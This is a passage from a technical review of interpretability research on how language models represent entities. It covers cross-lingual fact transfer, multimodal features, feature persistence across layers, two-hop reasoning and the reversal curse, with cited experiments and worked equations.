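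Part of the difficulty is linking an entity's names across languages. Bandarkar and colleagues made the models begin their reasoning with the name of the question's key entity in the source language, such as the Serbian name of a monastery for an English question about it. For Qwen3-235B, this reduced the difference in accuracy between same-script and cross-script questions from 6.6 to 4.1 points. On average over three models, accuracy rose by 2.1 points for questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 for the rest. The models could therefore retrieve some of the missing facts once they had the right name, but most of the gap remained. Goldman and colleagues got a larger gain by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the title of the source article, which raised its transfer score from 62% to 76%, but a title such as "Tobias Meister" can give away the answer.

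These tests cannot show how often a model read each fact during training. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and inserting texts about them into the training data of new models. A fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. For questions in language A, they fitted

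$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of appearances in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ measures how much reading a fact in language B is worth compared with reading it in A. If 100 appearances in English raised accuracy on English questions by 10 points, and 100 in Arabic raised it by 0.09 points, the ratio would be 0.9%.

That was the average ratio in both directions for a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic. For English and Russian it was 1.9%, and for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic it was 5.9%. The straight line is an approximation, because accuracy rises more slowly after the first exposures, but the ratios are so low that this hardly affects the conclusion.

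Large commercial models can still transfer most of their facts on Goldman and colleagues' test. Even at a ratio of 5%, reading a fact 1,000 times in German counts as much as reading it 50 times in English, which may be enough for a model to answer a question correctly. Commercial models are also larger and get further training, so their ratios may be higher.

### What prevents the facts from spreading

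English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and subject matter. To find out which difference matters, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own tokens, so "company" was a different token in each copy. The ratio was −2.6%, effectively zero, and neither training a larger model nor using the same texts for both copies helped.

A word and its duplicate did not have similar input vectors, although the two copies' sets of vectors had similar structure and a linear map could largely align them. This is close to a case where representations can be translated between the copies but are not integrated.

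When Gaber and colleagues forced each word and its duplicate to share half the numbers in their input vectors, the ratio rose to 82.7%. With a fifth shared, it was 8.6%. When each pair started with identical vectors that training could then change, the ratio was 78.6%. So these models can share facts between the copies, but normal training doesn't create enough overlap and removes some of the overlap that exists at the start.

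For real languages, researchers replaced each Arabic word with its English translation from a dictionary, kept the Arabic word order, and spelled words missing from the dictionary in Latin letters. This raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small model. With Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. The ratio for Arabic was 3.0% when they shuffled the dictionary so that the English words had the wrong meanings, and about zero when they changed only the alphabet. Overlapping tokens therefore help when their meanings match. Most of the gap between real languages remained even with the correct dictionary, so separate tokens explain only part of it.

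### How shared concepts and unshared facts can coexist

A model could have a shared representation of a city and still store facts about it separately for each language. Suppose that at layer 3 the city's English name has the activation $(1,0)$ and its Arabic name $(0,1)$, and that later layers convert both into the same vector $c$. The model then trains on English news about the city's new mayor, and an MLP at layer 3 learns to add a vector $u$ for the mayor, scaled by $b^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation. Because the news contains only the English name, training might set $b = (1,0)$, which makes the scale 1 for the English name and 0 for the Arabic one. By layer 15 the English name leads to $c + u$ and the Arabic name to $c$. A patching experiment at that layer would show a shared representation of the city, but only the English name's activation would include information about the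 mayor.

This matches two findings about real models. Early layers do much of the recall at an entity's name, while the features that languages share appear mostly in the middle layers. It also explains why sharing the input vectors helped so much in the experiment with two copies of English. In another, more direct experiment, Gaber and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed the activations for English and Arabic versions of a text towards each other, and the ratio still reached only 2.5%. However, the penalty applied to averages over stretches of text, so it may not have aligned the activations for individual names.

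A model may also store a fact in a usable form but fail to retrieve it in the language of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers wrongly when it reasons in English but finds the right entity when it reasons in Japanese. Reasoning in Japanese may provide better cues for retrieving the fact, so the example doesn't show that the model stores facts separately for the two languages.

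Models carry facts across languages more easily when the facts are in the prompt than when they are in the weights. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pairs of Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, where only the second contained the answer. They used only facts from after each model's training data ended and removed questions the model could answer without the articles. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 found the answer about equally well in either language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did worse when the question was in English, by 12 to 18 percentage points. When Ki and colleagues altered the English article to contradict the other one, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question.

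### Features for one entity in words and pictures

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character and pictures of the word "spider". It also responded to ordinary spiders, so it did not represent only the character. The neuron was in the part of CLIP that processes images, so it could respond to a word only when the word appeared in an image.

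In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that the feature responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in several languages, and to images of it. Only this bridge produces the feature's strongest activations, though other bridges and landmarks can activate it weakly. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model steered every conversation to the bridge and claimed to be the bridge.

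This is good evidence for a shared representation of one particular entity, with the usual caution about features from a single learned dictionary. But the intervention set the feature to a value far outside its normal range. It shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it doesn't show whether a photograph of the bridge gives the model access to everything it has learned about the bridge from text.

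### Does a recognised picture lead to the stored facts?

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested this access with 14 vision-language models, which take both images and text. Many of these models join an existing language model to an image network with a small *adapter*, which converts the image network's output into vectors the language model can process. Others, called native models, learn from images and text together from the start.

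Venhoff and colleagues showed each model a picture from Wikipedia and asked it to identify the main entity. If the model was wrong, they discarded the picture. Otherwise, they asked a factual question about the entity, such as who invented it, and compared the answer with the one from a text-only run that contained the entity's name. For adapter models, this run used the original language model. Each comparison covered 1,000 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first.

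| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (adapter) | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (adapter) | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B (adapter) | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B (adapter) | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (adapter) | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B (native) | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o (native) | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

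Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures, although differences of two or three points on 1,000 questions may be due to chance. The large drops were all in adapter models. Qwen2.5-VL, which also has an adapter but was trained on far more images and text, showed little or no drop.

The comparison has a weakness for adapter models, because learning to process images also changes the language model's weights and may erase some of its knowledge. Such a model might then do worse even with the name in text. Written reasoning is a partial check on this, because the model can write the name and then recall facts from its own text. This closed the gap for both Pixtral models and narrowed it by more than half for LLaVA-1.5-13B, so those models had kept much of the knowledge. But the gap stayed at 18 points for LLaVA-MORE-8B.

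Venhoff and colleagues then found that the layers that mattered in the text-only models were early layers at the entity's name and later layers at the last position. When given a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a similar pair of sites, but the three LLaVA models tested used only the later site. The paper's explanation is that the LLaVA models recognise the entity too late to use the early layers that would recall facts about it.

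To test this, Venhoff and colleagues stored the outputs of early MLPs while the text-only model processed the name, then inserted them into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. On questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly, this corrected 35% of LLaVA's answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. But the comparison favours the first method, because they chose its position by estimating where the outputs would most promote the text-only model's answer. The outputs may also already contain the answer, in which case inserting them supplies the missing fact without showing that the LLaVA model could have retrieved it.

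Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed, using the average activation over the words of the question. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high throughout. These results show at which layer information about the object reaches the question's words, but the model could have identified the object earlier, at the image tokens. They also do not show when a model identifies a particular person or building, because the probes were only trained to distinguish kinds of object.

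These experiments make late recognition a plausible explanation for the LLaVA models' results. A similar explanation has been given for facts that fail to transfer between languages. In both cases, a shared representation in the middle layers is of limited use if recall depends on earlier layers. The results for Gemma and Qwen show that models that process images can avoid this problem.

### Neurons for one person in the human brain

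Human brains also contain cells that respond to the same person in both pictures and text. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Researchers call such neurons *concept cells*.

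Rey and colleagues reported in 2025 that these responses hardly depend on context. Across two stories about the same person or place, nearly all the neurons that responded to that person or place did so in much the same way. Many activations in language models are more sensitive to context than these neurons, and change with the words around a name.

The comparison supports the claim that both brains and artificial networks can have internal states that respond selectively to a particular entity across words and pictures, but it doesn't show that they work in the same way. A concept cell is a single neuron, whereas a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is a direction that usually involves many artificial neurons. Researchers can show each patient only a limited number of pictures, so a cell that seems specific to Halle Berry may also respond to people whose pictures they didn't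 show. People who recognise her in a photograph can usually recall what they have read about her, but recording which neurons respond doesn't show that concept cells make this possible.

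## Does an entity keep the same representation from layer to layer?

Every layer changes the activation at a word such as "Texas", so the model's representation of Texas may change too. This matters most when some layers identify the entity a text is about and other layers have to use the result. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to identify Texas first.

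### What can happen to a direction

Layers only add to the residual stream. Let $v$ be a unit vector that stands for Texas, $h_0$ the activation at the input, and $u_k$ everything that layer $k$ adds. The component along $v$ after layer $\ell$ is then

$$v^\top h_\ell = v^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} v^\top u_k$$

A direction therefore persists unless some layer adds its negative. It can still lose influence, because activations grow longer with depth and each layer rescales its input before using it. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed this growth for several models in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Suppose the component along $v$ is 3 and the rest of the activation has length 4, so the cosine between the activation and $v$ is 0.6. If later layers add nothing along $v$ but increase the length of the rest to 30, the component is still 3, but the cosine falls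 to about 0.1.

A layer can also replace $v$ with another vector $w$ by adding $w - v$. If $w = Av$ for every entity, with the same matrix $A$, the representation is translatable between the two depths. The new vector may also represent Texas as a predicted word instead of a word in the text. Wang and Sun suspect a gap between these two roles.

### Matching the features of neighbouring layers

Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer, so they have to work out which features in one layer correspond to which in the next. They can compare the features' directions or the tokens on which the features are active.

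Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared feature activity in GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens and counted two features as a match if their activity correlated at 0.95 or higher. A feature for the word "panic" had a close match at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, but most features did not. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same GPT-2 dictionaries but compared the features' directions, and counted a cosine similarity of 0.3 as a match. The table shows the share of features that had no match in the neighbouring layer.

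| Layers | GPT-2 Small, by activity | GPT-2 Small, by direction | Gemma 2 2B, by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | over 50% | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| 1 and 2 | over 50% | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | up to 80% | 30–40% | under 5% |

The large change after layer 0 is unsurprising, since the first layer's input mainly represents individual tokens and attention has not yet added any context. For the later layers of GPT-2, the two methods disagree mostly because of their thresholds. A correlation of 0.95 is so strict that a feature can miss it if the next layer's dictionary divides up the texts a little differently. A cosine of 0.3 is three times the average for random pairs, but it is still lenient because each feature has 24,576 candidates in the next layer, and the best of so many will be well above average. Some of the mismatch also comes from the dictionaries, since *A Testable Theory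 of Atomic Features* (2026) found that dictionaries of the same size for the same model shared only 50% to 76% of their features when they differed in sparsity. The true rate of persistence in GPT-2 probably lies between the two estimates.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether features that disappeared were still present in the part of the next layer's activation that that layer's dictionary failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia. Most of the information the new feature needs was therefore already in layer 1. In Cho and colleagues' data, features that respond to only one word persisted more strongly than the others, which may help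 the representations of short, common names persist.

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) tested how many layers features persist for in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They paired every feature in one layer with exactly one feature in another, choosing the pairs with the most similar weights. A language model then compared the descriptions of the paired features. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

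Before layer 10, hardly any pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame the dictionaries, which differed in their average number of active features (141 in layer 2 but 59 in layer 3, for instance). Matching worked better between dictionaries with similar averages.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, traced where features come from. For each feature at the end of a layer, they found the feature most similar in direction in the layer's input, in its attention output and in its MLP output. A feature that resembles only something in the input has probably come through unchanged, while one that resembles only something in the MLP output is probably new. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer new features appeared after about layer 18. Removing the best match switched off the later feature more often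 than removing a random one of the five best matches, so similarity of direction is some evidence of a causal link.

But a feature can also depend on an earlier one with a very different direction. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched Pythia-160M for cases in which a feature before an MLP and a feature in the MLP's output together predict a third feature afterwards. In 38,125 of these cases, removing the MLP's feature changed the third one by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of them, neither of the first two features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. A partial check on Gemma-3-4B gave 53.6%. These results show that matching by direction misses many of the steps in which a model derives one feature from another, as it must to get from Dallas to Texas. They don't measure how many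 features change direction, because the search looks specifically for features that an MLP alters.

### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues avoided the matching problem by training a single autoencoder on activations from every layer, so each feature has the same direction throughout the network. For a given token, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. They had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active, because activations in neighbouring layers are fairly similar.

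The measure was the variance of the layer number at which a feature is active. Suppose a feature is active only in layer 4 for half of its tokens and only in layer 12 for the other half. Its variance is 16 over all tokens but 0 for any single token, so the single-token variance is 0% of the total. If the feature were instead equally active in layers 4 to 12 for every token, the share would be 100%. The actual share was about 1% to 10%. Over all tokens, however, a typical feature was spread widely across layers, with a variance 54% to 88% as large as that of all features taken together.

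This seems to conflict with features that last for five layers. One possible reason is that the autoencoder allowed only 32 active features per activation, so a feature whose strength stays the same can drop out when later layers add stronger ones. Lawson and colleagues also tested whether changes of direction were responsible. Before training the autoencoder, they used linear maps to convert each layer's activations into the format of the last layer. Features then stayed active over more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. The differences these maps correct therefore explain only part of the change. However, other researchers had fitted the maps to predict the next token, so the maps may not preserve everything about an entity.

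*Crosscoders*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow a feature to change direction. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a way to track features that layers share, whereas separate dictionaries often learn redundant features. In its usual form, a crosscoder reconstructs the activation at each layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat h_\ell = W^{(\ell)} z + b^{(\ell)}$$

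A crosscoder has one list $z$ of feature activities for all layers but a different matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ for each, so a feature's direction can change from layer to layer. If Texas has the vector $(1,0)$ in layer 5 and $(0,1)$ in layer 15, the cosine between them is 0, and matching by direction would fail to link them. A crosscoder can have a single Texas feature with both vectors.

That description is right if the layers in between turn the first vector into the second. But a crosscoder would learn the same feature if layer 15 had obtained Texas from a different word, because the two vectors only have to occur together. It could even combine "Dallas" in early layers with "Texas" in later ones. A limit on the number of active features favors such combinations, because one combined feature uses less of the limit than two separate ones. Laptev and colleagues describe this type of architecture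 as ensuring persistent features "by design". A crosscoder can show which directions occur together at different depths, and a feature can have a near-zero vector in layers where it plays no part. It is an assumption that these directions form one continuing representation, and testing it requires an intervention.

Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design but abandoned it. With a single set of feature activities for the whole network, they could not have seen at which layer a feature becomes active.

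### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Two-step questions test whether later layers can use an entity that earlier layers have identified. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to identify Texas, which the text doesn't mention, and then look up its capital. Texas is the answer to the first step, like a word about to be output, and the subject of the second, like a name in the input. If its representations in these two roles have nothing in common, the second step can fail even though the model can recall each fact separately.

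Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This doesn't prove that it first identified the state as Texas, because Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts and the model may simply associate them. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested this by replacing the Texas features active on this prompt with California features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so later layers must have used the representation of the state. The study also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which contributes to the normal answer alongside the path through Texas.

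The California features came from a question in which the model also had to infer the state. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can use an inferred state, but not whether they use the same representation when the text contains the word "California".

Models often fail at such questions even when they can state both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Press and colleagues named this the *compositionality gap*. It also cites evidence that models often identify the middle entity correctly but then don't use it in higher layers.

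### Feeding late activations back into earlier layers

Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). In their example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may identify John Lennon only after the layers that contain the fact about his wife. Suppose a model has 32 layers, retrieves facts about spouses in layers 5 to 15, and identifies Lennon in layer 18. The remaining 14 layers have a representation of Lennon but may be unable to retrieve his wife's name.

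Researchers can test whether an entity keeps the same representation from layer to layer by copying a late activation back into an earlier layer, because the layers in between then process it a second time. Such transfers corrected up to 66% of wrongly answered questions, counting a question as corrected if at least one transfer produced the right answer.

This percentage includes every case where at least one of the layer pairs tried produced a repair, which is easier to achieve than a repair by a fixed procedure. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The late activation may also already contain some information about the answer, which a second pass could strengthen. But the right answer is a specific name, so luck is unlikely to account for most of the repairs.

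The transfers worked without any translation, so earlier layers could use the late activations as they were, at least for some questions. This agrees with Morand and colleagues' finding that names can be regenerated from middle-layer activations, which suggests that early layers can partly use those activations directly. Their results improved when they first passed the activations through a trained linear map.

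### Facts that the model learned separately

Familiar facts are an imperfect test, because a model may have read about Dallas, Texas and Austin in the same document. Invented facts avoid this problem. Wang and Sun trained models on statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", where the letters stand for arbitrary phrases. A model that combines them as it learns should also come to know that Z equals 8, and could then use this result to work out further values. Standard transformers failed completely, even when the problem needed only one such deduction. (The task also requires a model to reverse a stored fact, at which transformers are notoriously bad, so it is harder than the question about Dallas.)

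Wang and Sun then used a model that predicts an entity's representation instead of its name. Its upper layers must produce the same vector that its lower layers produce when they read the name, so the entity's representation as an answer matches its representation as a subject. With a memory layer that keeps similar names apart, the model did well on problems that had up to about 6,500 facts and an unknown value three steps away from the known ones. Two commercial models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the facts in the prompt and reasoned at length in writing, but their accuracy fell more sharply as the number of facts grew.

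The success of this design supports the idea that ordinary transformers lack a link between the two roles. This evidence is not conclusive, because Wang and Sun had to specify in advance where in the network the entity representations are, and because their design differs from a standard transformer in several ways.

Two-step reasoning can be difficult even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with texts of seven short sentences. Three give a person's birth year, three state that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks a question. For example, a model might have to give Anna's birth year after reading that Ben was born in 1971 and that Anna was born in the same year as Ben. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%,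 but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other model in the comparison did better than guessing. Changing the wording, answer format or subject had little effect.

Models can do better if training targets this skill. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains models to carry out intermediate steps internally. On two-step questions, these models were about as accurate as models that write out their reasoning. When the training data contained all the necessary facts, they outperformed other methods without written reasoning by more than 20%.

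The newest commercial models usually avoid the problem by writing out intermediate steps. When a model writes "Texas", the word enters the network again at the first layer, which has the same effect as Biran and colleagues' transfers. Correct answers reached this way are therefore not evidence that the model can combine the facts internally. The low scores of 8-billion-parameter models also don't show that the largest current models would score low, because the largest models have had far more training.

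### A missing link, a translation or too few layers?

For familiar facts, the evidence is hard to reconcile with a completely missing link. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the state it had inferred to find a capital, and in Biran and colleagues' experiments, earlier layers could use an entity that the model had identified in later ones. When moving the entity's representation to an earlier layer fixes a failure, the best explanation is that the model had too few suitable layers left after it found the middle entity. The same explanation is plausible for models that recognise a picture too late to recall facts about it. A deeper model would do better only if its extra layers also stored the relevant facts.

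Translation between layers probably also contributes. Most features do not keep the same direction through the whole network, and a linear map makes activations from late layers easier for early layers to use. But some transfers work without a map, so part of the representation must be usable at both depths.

A shortage of layers is a less convincing explanation for the failures with new facts. A model with 8 billion parameters should have enough layers for two lookups in a text of seven sentences, and Wang and Sun's standard transformers failed at even a single deduction. These models may never have learned to treat an entity they have just inferred as the subject of a new question. The success of targeted training suggests that ordinary training rewards this too little for models to learn it.

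An extension of Biran and colleagues' experiment could separate the three explanations. When a model answers the question about Dallas incorrectly, an experimenter could insert three activations for Texas into an early layer, one at a time: the late activation unchanged, the late activation after a linear map fitted on other states, and the activation that the written word "Texas" normally produces there. If the unchanged activation led to "Austin", the model would only have lacked suitable layers. If the late activation worked only after the map, the late representation would be translatable into the early one. If only the activation from the written word worked, the link would be missing or too complicated for a linear map.

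## Does what a model learns about an entity in one context reach the others?

After training on the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", a language model can usually name Tom Smith's wife, but it often cannot name Mary Stone's husband. A model that added the fact to what it stores about both people would answer both questions.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named a failure in which a model trained on a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other. They invented celebrities that no model could have read about, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. When the question followed the trained order, the largest version of GPT-3 was right 50.0% of the time on name-first facts and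 96.7% on description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The training data also included other facts stated in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help.

The short form "A is B, so B is A" is a little misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two terms can produce a statement that does not follow, so a fair test has to use the inverse relation, such as "husband of" for "wife of".

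The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights. If the sentence about Tom Smith is in the prompt, capable models easily answer the reverse question, because attention can find "Mary Stone" in that sentence and copy the name that goes with it. When the fact is only in the weights, there is no sentence to search. Training has adjusted the network so that "Tom Smith's wife is" leads to "Mary Stone", but that adjustment doesn't have to make "Mary Stone" lead to "Tom Smith". Very small models may fail even when the fact is in the prompt, since *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports an "in-context reversal curse" in small GPT-2 models on sentences such as "The son of Michael is John".

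### How far it still holds

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. Asked about 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and it may have been trained to avoid revealing personal information.

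The gap between forward and reverse recall is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed it. Written reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. But GPT-5 may have read many of these facts in both orders, so the 74% does not show that it inferred the reverse order from the original.

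Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it. However, a model could choose correctly without storing the reverse link. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, it can start from "Oasis" and retrieve the club, which is the direction it learned.

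In a controlled test, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*) still found the reversal curse in a recent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on facts about invented celebrities. Without written reasoning, it failed on reversed questions even with 16 attempts at each. After training that rewarded useful reasoning, it did better, but still far worse than when the facts were in the prompt. In one successful attempt to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled many celebrities and checked each one's description until it found a match. Every check went from name to description, the direction in which it had learned the facts.

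Training on more text does not seem to fully solve the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare however large the collection. A rare fact may appear in only one order.

### Transformers can learn reversal when each concept has one vector

Wang and Sun's explanation starts from a case in which the reversal curse disappears. They created artificial entities and six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions. For a second group, it contained only one direction of each fact, chosen at random, and they tested the model on the other. The model could therefore learn the rule of inversion from the first group and had to apply it to the second.

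In the first version of the experiment, each entity and relation was a single item with its own trainable vector and no name, and the model predicted which entity completes a fact. The score was the *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives 1 if the right entity ranks first among the model's predictions, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Standard transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. A one-layer transformer's score rose from 0.823 with 2,500 entities in the first group to 0.964 with 100,000. The model trained only on ordinary forward prediction, without reversed copies of the test facts.

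Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Models that had to predict these names token by token scored 0.0% on reversal, whatever their depth. The facts and the rule were the same as before, so the names must have caused the failure. Wang and Sun propose two reasons why.

The first is *inconsistency* between how the model represents an entity when reading it and when predicting it. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" teaches the network to go from a representation of Tom in the lower layers to one of Mary in the upper layers. The reverse question requires going from Mary in the lower layers to Tom in the upper ones. If the network does not link the two representations of each person, what it learned from the original fact does not carry over to the reverse question. In the version without names, the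 model chose its answer by comparison with the concepts' own vectors, so it did not have to learn this link through spelling.

### How learning about one entity alters another

The second reason is *entanglement*, meaning that an update meant for one entity also changes the representation of another. Suppose that an MLP layer builds the vectors for two entities, $a$ and $b$, as weighted sums of the same columns $v_i$ of a weight matrix:

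$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

The numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are how strongly each entity's name activates the layer's hidden units. Training cannot change $a$ directly. It can only change the weights that produce it. Let $g_a = \partial L/\partial a$ and $g_b = \partial L/\partial b$ be the gradients of the loss $L$ with respect to the two vectors. If both entities occur in the same training step, the gradient for column $v_i$ is $\alpha_i g_a + \beta_i g_b$, which combines what both require. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient from the column. If the activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay fixed, multiplying each column's change by $\alpha_i$ and adding them up gives the change in $a$:

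$$\Delta a = -\eta \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\alpha_i g_a + \beta_i g_b) = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 g_a \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\, g_b$$

The first term is the update that $a$ needs. The second is the update that $b$ needs, scaled by how much the two names' activations overlap. The formula leaves out the residual connection and bias terms.

For example, let $\alpha = (1,1,0)$ for "Anna Reed" and $\beta = (0,1,1)$ for "Anna Cole", where the shared middle unit responds to "Anna". Then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 = 2$ and $\alpha\cdot\beta = 1$. Let $\eta = 0.1$, $g_a = (1,0)$ and $g_b = (0,-2)$. The update becomes

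$$\Delta a = -0.2\,(1,0) - 0.1\,(0,-2) = (-0.2,\; 0.2)$$

Anna Reed's vector should move only along the first coordinate, but it moves just as far along the second because of something the model learned about Anna Cole. A training step containing only Anna Cole would still have moved Anna Reed's vector by $(0, 0.2)$. Without the shared unit, the second term would be zero.

The same formula applies to two names for one entity, where overlap is useful. If $\alpha$ belongs to "Paris" and $\beta$ to "the French capital", a larger $\alpha\cdot\beta$ means that more of what the model learns under one name reaches the other. A network therefore needs a large overlap between names for the same entity and a small one between names for different entities, but spelling is a poor guide to which names refer to the same entity. This may partly explain why the models trained on two copies of English shared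 almost no facts between the copies until the duplicate words had overlapping input vectors.

### Predicting the concept instead of the name

To remove the inconsistency, Wang and Sun used the same design they had used for arithmetic problems, in which the model predicts an entity's representation instead of its name. The lower layers, which they call the recognition module, supply the vectors for "Tom Smith" and "wife", and the upper layers, the semantic module, use them to predict the vector for "Mary Stone". Training rewards the model for making its prediction closer to this vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. The design follows the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, in which a network predicts representations instead of raw input.

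The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for different depths, averaged over three runs.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Models that predict concepts can perform reversal, but their scores fall as they get deeper. Wang and Sun attribute this to entanglement, which accumulates from layer to layer. Depth alone is an unlikely cause, because models with 18 layers did well when entities had no names. Scores also fell when more entities shared each name token, dropping to nearly zero in deeper models when the number rose from ten to 20.

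A wider network, with 1,280 numbers per activation instead of 768, helped only a little. A *memory layer* helped much more. This very wide layer has only a few units active at a time, so different names can activate entirely different units, which makes $\alpha\cdot\beta$ zero. It had about as many parameters as the wider network's recognition module, so size does not explain its advantage. Separating the entities helped only after Wang and Sun had removed the inconsistency. When they added the memory layer to a model that still predicted names token by token, reversal failed again.

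The memory layer also relies on each entity having exactly one name, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that the layer would hinder learning if entities had synonyms. It prevents Anna Reed from becoming entangled with Anna Cole, but it would also separate "Paris" from "the French capital".

### Is the training objective to blame?

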